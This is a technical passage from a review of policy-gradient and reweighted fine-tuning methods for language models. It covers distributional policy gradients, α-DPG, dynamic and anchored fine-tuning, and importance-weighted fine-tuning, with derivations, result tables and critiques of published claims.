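REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline can also be derived from the pairwise loss of Yao and colleagues, described with AWR. The first gradient step on that loss is the REINFORCE update, and the derivation never assumes that the samples came from the current model, so they call the method natively off-policy. Their own three-answer example shows that it does not work on all data. They conclude that training on old samples requires limiting how far the policy moves, choosing the samples deliberately, or both.

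AsymRE is an example of the first, since its shift is a KL penalty towards the old policy. A method from the Kimi team instead penalises the squared change in each sample's log-probability. GRPO limits movement by clipping. It stops updating a token in an above-average answer once the token's importance ratio exceeds an upper limit, usually 1.2, and a token in a below-average answer once the ratio falls below a lower limit, usually 0.8, which means its probability has fallen by 20 per cent.

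Yao and colleagues tested the effects of clipping and the importance ratio separately by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with stale samples. Removing the ratio but keeping the clipping made almost no difference, while training collapsed under REINFORCE, which used neither. Widening the clipping limits to 0.4 and 3 made learning faster without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model. So for moderately old samples, the protection in GRPO seems to come mostly from clipping, which stops the updates, and very little from the ratio, which corrects their average.

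They also tried dropping some wrong answers and, separately, giving high-reward answers more weight. Both methods performed about as well on GSM8K as clipping with wide limits. On a larger set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with extra weight on high-reward answers obtained higher rewards than one trained with GRPO, at a similar distance from the initial model.

Weighting each advantage r_i − r̄ more heavily for better answers is equivalent to using the weighted average reward as the baseline and adding a supervised term. That term resembles the one in AsymRE but gives more weight to better answers. It is zero when all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, so a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on the model, whereas AsymRE would train the model to repeat them.

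## Distributional policy gradients: an exact baseline for matching a fixed target distribution

Reward-weighted regression and AWR change their target every round, because each new target reweights samples from the latest policies. Distributional policy gradients (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, keep one target throughout training, so their baseline never goes out of date. A corrected form of this baseline, unlike the baselines in the previous section, leaves the expected gradient unchanged when the samples come from earlier policies.

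### Choosing a target

The trainer first defines an unnormalised target P(y), which assigns a non-negative number to every output. Dividing it by the normalising constant Z = Σ P(y) gives the target distribution q. Usually P reweights the original model, π_ref. With right-or-wrong rewards, the natural choice is P(y) = π_ref(y) r(y), which removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Z is then the original model's success rate.

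Suppose the original model writes one correct solution 30 per cent of the time, another 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Then Z is 0.4, and the target gives the two solutions probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent. The REINFORCE objective does not favour this mixture over any other, since every model that is always right gets a reward of 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and proves that, of all the distributions that are always right, the target has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

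A target can also describe a collection of outputs, for example by requiring that half of all generated biographies mention a woman. A reward for single outputs cannot express this requirement, because no individual biography violates it.

DPG minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q log π, which is the ordinary supervised loss with q as the source of the examples. The trainer can compute P for any given output but has no direct way to sample from q. Sampling the original model and discarding the failures works when Z is large, but not when one output in 100,000 qualifies. DPG samples the current model instead and reweights:

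Σ q ∇ log π = (1/Z) Σ P ∇ log π

= (1/Z) × E over y from π of [ (P/π) ∇ log π ]

### A reward that cannot be maximised

The last line has the same form as REINFORCE with a reward of P/π. But the average of this reward is Σ π × P/π = Σ P = Z for every model that gives all the target's outputs some probability, so there is nothing to maximise.

The resemblance is misleading because P/π depends on the parameters. The gradient of its average therefore has a second term, Σ π ∇(P/π), which equals −Σ P ∇ log π and cancels the first term exactly. DPG leaves out the second term and follows only the first, which lowers the cross-entropy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, contrast this with the KL-penalised reward r − β log(π/π_ref). That reward also depends on the parameters, but its second term is −β times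 the average of ∇ log π, which is zero, so the policy gradient is the true gradient of the average penalised reward.

The derivation of AWR showed that maximising a reward with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖q) for an exponential target q. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with such a penalty also matches a distribution, but with the arguments of the divergence swapped relative to DPG, which minimises KL(q‖π). The order matters when the model cannot match q perfectly. KL(q‖π) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any output that is possible under q. KL(π‖q) can stay finite in that case, and it mainly penalises the model for producing outputs that are unlikely under q.

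### The normalising constant as a baseline

The ratio P/π can be very noisy, so Korbak and colleagues borrow the baseline from REINFORCE. They subtract Z, which is the same for every output and so drops out of the average like any other baseline:

E over y from π of [ (P/π − Z) ∇ log π ] = Σ P ∇ log π

Z is the mean of P/π, so it corresponds to the mean reward in REINFORCE. The mean reward changes whenever the model does, so old estimates of it become outdated, but Z does not depend on the model's parameters, so a trainer can average estimates of it over the whole run.

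The earlier prompt has two equally likely answers, with rewards 2 and 1. If P is π_ref times the reward, P is 1 for the better answer and 0.5 for the worse one, so Z is 1.5 and the target gives the better answer a probability of 2/3. The table leaves out the constant factor 1/Z.

| Current probability of better answer | Expected gradient | Variance without baseline | Variance with Z as baseline |
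|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.002 |
| 0.667 (target) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.35 | 1.91 | 0.87 |

At the target, P/π equals Z for every output, so with the baseline every sample gives an update of exactly zero. This is true for any number of outputs, whereas the zero in the first row occurs only because there are two. Without the baseline, the updates at the target cancel only on average, so individual updates still move the model away from the solution. In the last row, the model produces the worse answer too rarely. One sample in ten then has a ratio of 5, and the baseline removes only about half the variance.

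A model that answers prompts needs a separate Z for each prompt, so each estimate uses far fewer samples. An independent error in the Z that the trainer subtracts only adds noise. An error in the factor 1/Z is more serious because it changes the prompt's weight relative to others. When rewards are binary (right or wrong), omitting this factor, as AWR does, favours prompts that the original model often answered correctly.

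### Samples from another distribution

If the samples come from μ instead of π, the weight becomes P/μ:

E over y from μ of [ (P/μ) ∇ log π ] = Σ P ∇ log π

When μ is the original model π_ref and P is π_ref times the reward, P/μ is the reward, so DPG on these samples is reward-weighted fine-tuning. The missing importance ratio is not needed here, because the aim is to match a fixed target rather than to maximise reward.

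Subtracting plain Z would add a KL term to the objective, as in the previous section. Korbak and colleagues subtract Z × π/μ instead:

E over y from μ of [ Z (π/μ) ∇ log π ] = Z Σ ∇π = 0

The weights still average to zero, since Σ P − Z Σ π = 0.

In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9, training on the stored samples stopped at p = 0.217. Subtracting 9.2 from both rewards changes the expected gradient to 0.16 at every p, so training never stops. Subtracting 9.2 × π/μ instead leaves the expected gradient and the stopping point unchanged.

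The proof uses nothing specific to DPG. For any weights and any constant b, a trainer can subtract b × π/μ from the weights without changing the expected gradient, as long as μ can produce every output that π can. Making many passes over a stored batch violates this condition, because the batch contains only a few of the possible outputs. The subtracted term then lowers the probability of the stored outputs as a group, though this effect fades as those outputs become unlikely, much like the tapered penalties in TOPR.

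The correction can also add more variance than the baseline removes. For the earlier 1,000-token answer, with a ratio of about 21,000, the subtracted term at Z = 0.2 would be about 4,200, while the reward is 1. A 40-token answer with the same change per token would have a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio-corrected baseline is therefore practical for long answers only while π and μ are very close.

### The 2022 experiments

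Korbak and colleagues worked with 40-token texts and GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They sampled from an older copy of the model and replaced it with the current one whenever they estimated that the current one was closer to the target. This kept the ratios moderate.

Six of the ten tasks required every text to have some property, such as containing the word "amazing" or having a positive sentiment. The other four, on generated biographies, included target proportions, such as a quarter of the texts on each of four topics. With the baseline, the model met the constraints better on seven tasks and stayed closer to the original model on all ten. The baseline also lowered the variance of the gradient on the two tasks examined more closely, with three random seeds each.

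The baseline helped most clearly with small batches. On the "amazing" task, training with the baseline and 256 samples per batch took about a million samples before half the texts contained "amazing". With 2,048 samples per batch, it took four million. Without the baseline, training with the smaller batches never reached that level.

The effect on final quality is less certain. Korbak and colleagues write that divergence from the target was smaller with the baseline on all ten tasks, but their numbers show this for only nine. On the tenth, which combined sports with a balance of pronouns, the divergence rose from 0.24 to 0.87. These figures are estimates, and some cannot be right, because on another task the untrained model has a divergence of 0.00 from the target but scores only 0.09 out of 1 for meeting the constraints. The main comparison also has no error bars, although they write that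 differences between seeds were negligible. Some of the gains, such as 1.68 to 1.67 for positive sentiment, are too small to mean much.

Plain REINFORCE met the six single-property constraints every time, but usually with nonsensical text. When it was rewarded for mentioning WikiLeaks, 570 of its 10,000 samples were the same text, which mostly repeated the words "committee chair". Neither version of DPG collapsed like this, so in these experiments the choice of objective mattered far more than the baseline.

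### Distribution matching with verifiable rewards

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply the idea to theorem proving. Their target is the original model's distribution restricted to proofs that a checker accepts. They point out that rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the original model's samples has the same objective. DPG wastes fewer samples because it draws them from the current model, which succeeds more often as it trains. It also cannot overfit a fixed pool of samples, because it keeps generating new ones.

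Their method, α-DPG, weights each answer by

(q/π)^(1−α) − 1

before subtracting a baseline. At α = 0 this is DPG with the exact baseline, which is 1 after division by Z. As α approaches 1, the power approaches 1 for every right answer and stays at 0 for wrong ones, which gives REINFORCE. Intermediate values use divergences between KL(q‖π) and KL(π‖q). The exact baseline is peculiar to α = 0, since for other values the average of the power changes with the model. Kruszewski and colleagues use the leave-one-out mean throughout.

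The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter prover, trained with four attempts per problem on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tested on 200 others. The version of GRPO used here does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
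| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

With 256 attempts, the model trained at α = 0.25 solved 15 more of the 200 problems than the model trained with GRPO alone, but only three more than the model trained with GRPO and a KL penalty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from staying near the original model, and less from the choice of divergence that Kruszewski and colleagues emphasise.

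None of the runs came close to the target, either. The original model solved 86.5 per cent of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, so a model that matched the target perfectly would solve at least that share on the first attempt. The model trained at α = 0 solved 61.8 per cent. The differences between the methods may be due as much to how far each had progressed after 200 updates as to where it would eventually converge. Kruszewski and colleagues leave this question open.

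Estimating Z more carefully, from 128 samples of the original model, gave no clear improvement over using the four attempts that each update already needed. Large ratios caused more trouble than estimating Z. Training was unstable at α of 0.5 or below unless the weights were capped, and a cap changes the expected update whenever it takes effect.

If Z is estimated from the same group of answers, DPG's first step at α = 0 is the same as that of MaxRL with its control variate, up to a constant factor. At that point π = π_ref, so the estimate of Z is K/M, the share of right answers, and each answer's weight is r_i × M/K − 1. After that the methods differ, because MaxRL's target changes with every update. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) writes MaxRL as minimising KL(q‖π), where the target q is a filtered version of the current model. If training has by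 chance made one correct solution more common than another, MaxRL keeps the new proportions, while DPG pulls the model back to the original ones.

Other recent methods match a target by minimising KL(π‖q). *GFlowRL* (2026) describes a family of them that uses trajectory balance, a loss equal to the squared difference between log π + log Z and log P, usually with a learned Z. On fresh samples, the gradient for the model is twice the score times

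log(π/P) + log Z

When the samples come from the current policy, log Z multiplies the score by the same number for every output, so it is an ordinary baseline and an error in it adds only noise. On old samples, an error in log Z can shift the solution, but with the correct value the expression is zero at π = q for every output, regardless of where the samples came from. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) also uses the learned Z to choose which prompts to train on. This needs no extra sampling because Z is related to how often the model answers a prompt correctly.

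## Importance-weighted and dynamic fine-tuning: treating demonstrations as policy gradient data

Distributional policy gradients take their fixed target from the original model, whereas demonstrations written by people or stronger models supply one from outside. A typical dataset has one demonstration y* per prompt and no wrong answers. Several recent papers interpret supervised fine-tuning on such data as a policy gradient method, conclude that its gradient is noisy or badly scaled, and correct it with new weights.

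We can check whether new weights only reduce variance by computing the expected update with and without them. If the two updates differ by more than a constant factor shared by all prompts and tokens, the weights have changed the objective, as they do in all the methods in this section.

### The 1/π reward

Wu and colleagues rewrite the supervised gradient in *On the Generalization of SFT* by inserting π/π:

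∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × (1[y = y*] / π(y)) × ∇ log π(y)

where 1[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for every other output. The right-hand side is the expected REINFORCE gradient for a reward of 1/π(y*) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. If the right answer in the one-logit example is the demonstration and p = 0.2, the reward is 5. The expected gradient is 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the derivative of log p.

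Writing the supervised gradient as a policy gradient correctly shows that supervised training pushes harder on unlikely demonstrations than a plain reward of 1, which would give a gradient of 0.16. The same algebra works for any likelihood gradient, including the one used to pre-train a model on web text. For any data source m, the average of ∇ log π over m equals the average of (m/π) ∇ log π over π. The rewriting therefore does not show that supervised learning is a defective kind of reinforcement learning.

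Training also cannot maximise 1/π as a reward, because its average is π(y*) × 1/π(y*) = 1 for every policy. Similarly, the average of P/π in distributional policy gradients is always Z.

Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/π for unstable training, and later papers describe it as a source of unbounded variance. The gradient estimate would be noisy if the trainer sampled responses from the model and counted only those that matched the demonstration. In the example, the estimate would be 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, a variance of 2.56. Supervised fine-tuning reads the demonstration from the dataset, so it gets 0.8 every time, and the only noise comes from which prompts and demonstrations are in the batch.

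The gradient ∇ log π = ∇π/π does not explode either, because for a softmax ∇π shrinks along with π. In the one-logit model the gradient is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. For a token from a full vocabulary, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is at most 2, by the formula Li and colleagues use for their token baseline.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss by the model's own probability and treats that probability as a constant when differentiating. This cancels the 1/π:

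π × ∇ log π = ∇π

The method therefore maximises the probability of the demonstration instead of its logarithm, as Wu and colleagues themselves derive in an appendix.

Weighting a whole answer's loss by the answer's probability would give the policy gradient for a reward of 1 for an exact match. But if a demonstration has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the model would learn almost nothing from it. DFT therefore weights each token's loss by that token's probability. The resulting objective is the sum of the token probabilities, each given the earlier tokens of the demonstration, which equals the expected number of matches if the model sampled one token at each position.

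| Probability of the demonstrated token | Supervised gradient for its logit | DFT gradient for its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest updates on tokens with low probability under the model, whereas dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) makes them on tokens with a probability of one half. DFT's updates are equally small for tokens at 1 per cent and 99 per cent.

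The solutions can differ too. Suppose that after some phrase 60 per cent of the demonstrations continue with one word and 40 per cent with another. The supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces those proportions, while DFT's objective, 0.6π₁ + 0.4π₂, is highest when the model always picks the first word. Wu and colleagues observed this kind of polarisation after DFT. More training tokens had probabilities near 0 or 1, and the least likely ones were mostly commas and words such as "the" and "let". They suggest that a model need not fit such connecting words closely. The change of objective explains the pattern more directly, since a writer could easily have continued differently at these points.

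A good argument for the new objective, independent of variance, is that it is less sensitive to bad data. A faulty demonstration can raise the DFT loss by at most 1 per token, while its negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues also offer this explanation. The drawback is that the model learns slowly from any token it gives low probability, whether that token is wrong or merely new. MaxRL makes the opposite change, from p to log p, so that the model learns faster from difficult problems.

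### Gains in mathematics, and the sampling temperature

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column shows importance-weighted fine-tuning (iw-SFT), a method from the same period explained later in this section.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | DFT | iw-SFT |
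|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

DFT beat supervised fine-tuning on every model tested, and at all four learning rates tried with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 62.2 before fine-tuning, 54.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and 67.7 after DFT.

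These mathematics scores come from sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. DFT concentrates that distribution, and so does lowering the temperature, so some of the gain may be available without changing the training. A later comparison supports this. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning scored 60.7 on MATH and DFT scored 64.4, a gap of about 4 points. In the original experiment, the scores on a 500-problem subset of MATH were 43.8 and 64.9, a gap of about 21 points. The gap on AMC 2023 also shrank, from 19 points to 5. The two experiments may have differed in other details, but DFT's score on MATH barely changed while the supervised model's rose by 17 points, as one would expect if DFT mainly sharpens the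 output distribution.

Wu and colleagues also tried DFT on about 140,000 of the model's own correct answers. It averaged 35.4, against 24.0 for ordinary training on the same answers, 28.7 for PPO and 32.0 for GRPO. DFT is hardest to interpret as a corrected policy gradient here, because with 0/1 rewards and fresh samples, the first step of ordinary training on correct answers is already a policy gradient step, and any further weighting moves away from it. If the model writes one correct solution 30 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the policy gradient weights their score functions 3 to 1. Multiplying by the probability of the whole answer makes this 9 to 1, and continued training would eliminate the rarer solution.

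### Failures on medical questions and code

Wu and colleagues caution that ordinary fine-tuning may remain better for teaching facts. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a paper that later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, found that DFT can do real damage there. They trained models on 10,000 medical exam questions and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Their own method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty to DFT:

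L = L_DFT + λ KL(π_base‖π)

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning and λ is usually 0.05.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.3 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 60.0 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.5 | 68.1 | 56.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.9 | 33.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |

DFT left every model worse than it was before training. It also lowered the small Llama model's average on programming problems from 20.3 to 19.8, while supervised training raised it to 26.4 and ASFT raised it to 27.0. DFT did better with more data. With 100,000 medical questions, it overtook supervised training on the small Llama model, 38.1 to 35.7.

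The supervised baseline is weak. It made three of the five models worse and cut the largest model's score by more than half, so ASFT's margin over it partly reflects a poor choice of settings for supervised training. The paper also gives two different DFT averages for the small Llama model, 29.2 in one table and 26.0 in another, without explaining the difference. ASFT still improved all five models, though the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 0.6 points.

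Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to drift. DFT moved the model much further from its starting point than supervised training did, which is surprising because its gradients are smaller. They describe a feedback loop in which training concentrates on demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability.

The token gradients suggest how this could happen. Suppose a demonstrated token starts at a probability of 0.5 and updates on other examples push it down to 0.001. The supervised gradient that would raise it again has a size of 0.999, but DFT's is only 0.001, so the probability stays low. With two possible tokens and λ = 0.05, the KL penalty adds a gradient of 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.001), or about 0.025, which is 25 times as large as DFT's own. The penalty's gradient is zero at the starting point, so the first expected update of ASFT is identical to DFT's, and the penalty takes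 effect only after the model has moved.

The anchor seems to work only when combined with the probability weights. Adding the same kind of penalty to the ordinary supervised loss lowered the small Llama model's medical average to 31.0.

### Is the bound tighter?

Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer DFT. The lower bound behind reward-weighted regression holds for any positive function q in place of μ:

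J(π) ≥ E over μ of [ (q/μ) × r × (1 + log(π/q)) ]

They show that DFT on whole answers corresponds to a q proportional to each demonstration's frequency times its current probability, and claim that this gives a tighter bound than supervised fine-tuning whenever the probabilities differ between demonstrations.

The proof does not establish that DFT's bound is tighter than the supervised one, because it compares the two after dropping terms that do not depend on the parameters. These terms do not affect the optimisation of either bound, but they differ between the two, so a comparison must include them. At π = μ the supervised bound equals J, so no bound can be tighter there. For example, if both policies give two correct solutions probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, J and the supervised bound are both 0.4, while DFT's bound is about 0.01. The experiments may still favour DFT or ASFT, but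 this theorem does not explain why.

### The anchor in practice

ASFT has to run the original model alongside the trained one. For the small Llama model, this raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time from 0.52 to 0.65 hours, while GRPO took 51 hours. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and averaged 39.5 instead of 42.0.

The method has already reached large models. According to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the developers used it to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters. Their penalty is not quite the one above. They replace the KL divergence with

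0.1 × ( π_base/π − 1 − log(π_base/π) )

and evaluate it only at the demonstrated tokens. Averaged over tokens drawn from the current model, the expression in brackets would equal KL(π‖π_base), but demonstrated tokens do not come from the current model.

This makes a difference to the expected update. Combining the penalty with the DFT loss multiplies the token's score by

π − 0.1 × (1 − π_base/π)

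If the original model gave the token a probability of 0.01, this weight starts positive but falls to zero at π = 0.0113, where updates on that token alone would stop making it more likely. Any token that started below 0.025 has such a stopping point. With the full KL divergence and the same coefficient, the token's probability would instead settle at about 0.9 in a choice between two tokens. Updates on other tokens could still push a rare token past its stopping point, but the variant makes surprising material even harder to learn.

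### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, weight a demonstration by its current probability relative to the policy that produced it, whereas DFT uses the current probability alone. They start from the same bound and let q follow the model during training. The bound is exact where π = q, so it stays tight as the model improves, while the supervised bound loosens as the model moves away from μ.

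Their toy example is a two-armed bandit. The left arm succeeds half the time and the right arm always succeeds. If μ picks each arm equally often, a quarter of all attempts are successes on the left and half are successes on the right. Fine-tuning on the successes, however long it lasts, therefore ends with a policy that picks the left arm one third of the time and the right arm two thirds of the time, for a success rate of 83 per cent.

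Weighting each stored success by π/μ gives the left arm a weight of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and the right arm a weight of 4/3. The next fitted policy therefore picks the right arm 4/5 of the time, and the one after that 8/9. Fresh sampling gave the same sequence for the prompt with rewards of 2 and 1. With exact averages, importance weighting therefore has the same effect as drawing new samples, and with q = π at every step, the expected gradient equals ∇J.

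So iw-SFT restores the expected reward that filtered fine-tuning had replaced with a likelihood, but it adds noise because the ratios for long answers vary enormously. To control the noise in language models, Qin and Springenberg clip each token's ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8 and then clip the product. In robot control, they raise the ratio to a power k between 0 and 1. They also compute q from a slightly older copy of the model.

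They write that limiting the weights does not bias the algorithm, though it may lead to different optima. The bound remains valid for any q, but it guarantees improvement only over the policy at which it is exact, and with limited weights that is no longer the current policy. In the bandit, clipping the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8 stops training with the right arm's probability at 95 per cent. With a power of k = 0.5, training stops at 80 per cent, and in general the final odds of the right arm are 2^(1/(1−k)). Increasing k therefore moves the objective continuously from the likelihood of the successes, at k = 0, towards expected reward.

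The method also requires μ, but nobody can compute the probability that a person would have written a given text. For human-written data, Qin and Springenberg substitute a model fitted to the whole dataset, so that model's errors affect every weight.

In their language experiments, iw-SFT scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 64.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a score of 66.7 per cent means 20 correct answers. They also report that iw-SFT is competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms at learning robot control from recorded data.

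Other teams have had mixed results with iw-SFT. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it beat DFT on one of five models and did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the smallest Llama. Zhu and colleagues found that it scored slightly lower than supervised fine-tuning on code (25.7 against 26.4) and took about 16 times as long. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also compares iw-SFT with its own method, which eventually did better. But the iw-SFT loss in that paper weights each token by its own ratio, while Qin and Springenberg always use the ratio for the whole answer, so the comparison tests a different estimator.

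### Mixing demonstrations with the model's own answers

Gan and colleagues propose Group Fine-Tuning, which compares each demonstration with other answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the trainer collects one expert solution, three solutions from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It then weights each answer by its advantage within the group, as GRPO does.

The paper's title calls these advantages unbiased, but the paper doesn't prove this, and the claim is false if it refers to the gradient of expected reward. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only for answers drawn from the current model, and here half the group comes from elsewhere. If the four outside solutions are right and the model's four are wrong, the outside solutions get a weight of 1 and the model's get −1, even though the true policy gradient would be close to zero if the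 model almost never succeeds. The method depends on this bias, which provides a direction when the model can't find one from its own answers.

The model learns from demonstrations only when their group also contains wrong answers, because every weight is zero if all the answers are right. This probably explains why a small Qwen model scored 22.5 on olympiad problems after training on groups of only demonstrations, compared with 23.4 before training. It scored 32.7 when each group had two demonstrations and six of the model's own answers.

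A second component multiplies a token's loss by its probability, as in DFT, but only if that probability is below a threshold, with 0.7 working best. The paper justifies this by the factor 1/π, which explodes when π is small. However, the 1/π in its formula for the gradient does not follow from its formula for the loss. Differentiating the loss gives unlikely tokens a reduced weight, while the printed gradient gives them full weight and amplifies the likely ones.

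Both components helped in the experiments. On MATH, the small Qwen model scored 60.7 with neither, 63.9 with the threshold alone, 66.0 with the group weights alone and 70.5 with both. GRPO, with eight of the model's own answers per prompt, also scored 66.0. The same paper also tested DFT and ASFT on a Llama 3.2 model that had already been through instruction tuning. The model's score on AMC 2023 fell from 23.8 to 14.2 with DFT, 18.4 with ASFT and 19.5 with supervised training.

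### Weighting demonstrations by the failure rate

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own answers only to weight each demonstration. The model attempts each prompt twice, and the demonstration's weight is one minus the fraction of correct attempts, so it gets no weight if both attempts are correct.

The derivation begins with REINFORCE and a baseline equal to the success rate p. Splitting the expected gradient by outcome gives

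p × (1 − p) × (average score of right answers) − (1 − p) × p × (average score of wrong answers)

Because the dataset always supplies a right answer, Wen and colleagues replace the first p with 1 and drop the second term. They keep the p inside 1 − p and replace the average with the demonstration's score. They acknowledge that the result is "not an algebraic identity" and call it a surrogate gradient.

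In the one-logit model, with the right answer as the demonstration, the expected updates are easy to compare:

| Method | Objective | Gradient at p = 0.2 | Gradient at p = 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE or DFT | p | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | log p | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Online self-weighting | log p − p | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |

Supervised fine-tuning already favours the difficult prompt by a factor of 4 relative to expected reward. DFT removes this factor, and self-weighting increases it to 16. Both papers present their weights as bringing supervised training closer to reinforcement learning, yet the weights change this factor in opposite directions.

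Wen and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased for any number of attempts. Its expected value is (1 − p) times the supervised gradient, which differs from both the supervised gradient itself and the gradient of expected reward.

They also prove that the average squared length of the gradient is smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. Any weight below 1 shortens the gradient, and multiplying every gradient by 0.1 would reduce the squared length a hundredfold without making the direction more reliable. Self-weighting adds noise relative to the size of the update. The supervised gradient has no noise for a given prompt and demonstration. With self-weighting, two attempts at a prompt with p = 0.5 give a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a standard deviation of 71 per cent of the mean. At p = 0.8, this rises to 141 per cent.

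The experiments used 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems with solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. GRPO had eight attempts per prompt instead of two.

| Method | Qwen3 0.6B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 0.6B, GPQA | Qwen3 1.7B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 1.7B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0 | 14.1 | 56.4 | 25.8 |
| Supervised | 24.2 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 17.2 |
| Online self-weighting | 24.2 | 20.2 | 57.4 | 26.3 |
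| GRPO | 36.2 | 26.8 | 59.4 | 28.8 |

GRPO scored highest in all four columns, though self-weighting did better on some competition problems, such as AMC 2024, where it scored 17.8 to GRPO's 13.1 with the larger model. Wen and colleagues recommend their method for small sampling budgets, not as a general replacement for reinforcement learning. The GPQA scores are weak evidence of scientific knowledge. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so scores well below that probably reflect answers in the wrong format.

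With the larger model, self-weighting scored 5.2 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on MATH-500 but only 1.0 higher than the model before fine-tuning, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding the harm caused by supervised fine-tuning. Smaller updates on problems the model could already solve would avoid this harm even if the success rates carried no useful information. Wen and colleagues report that their weights also beat random ones, which suggests that the success rates do help.
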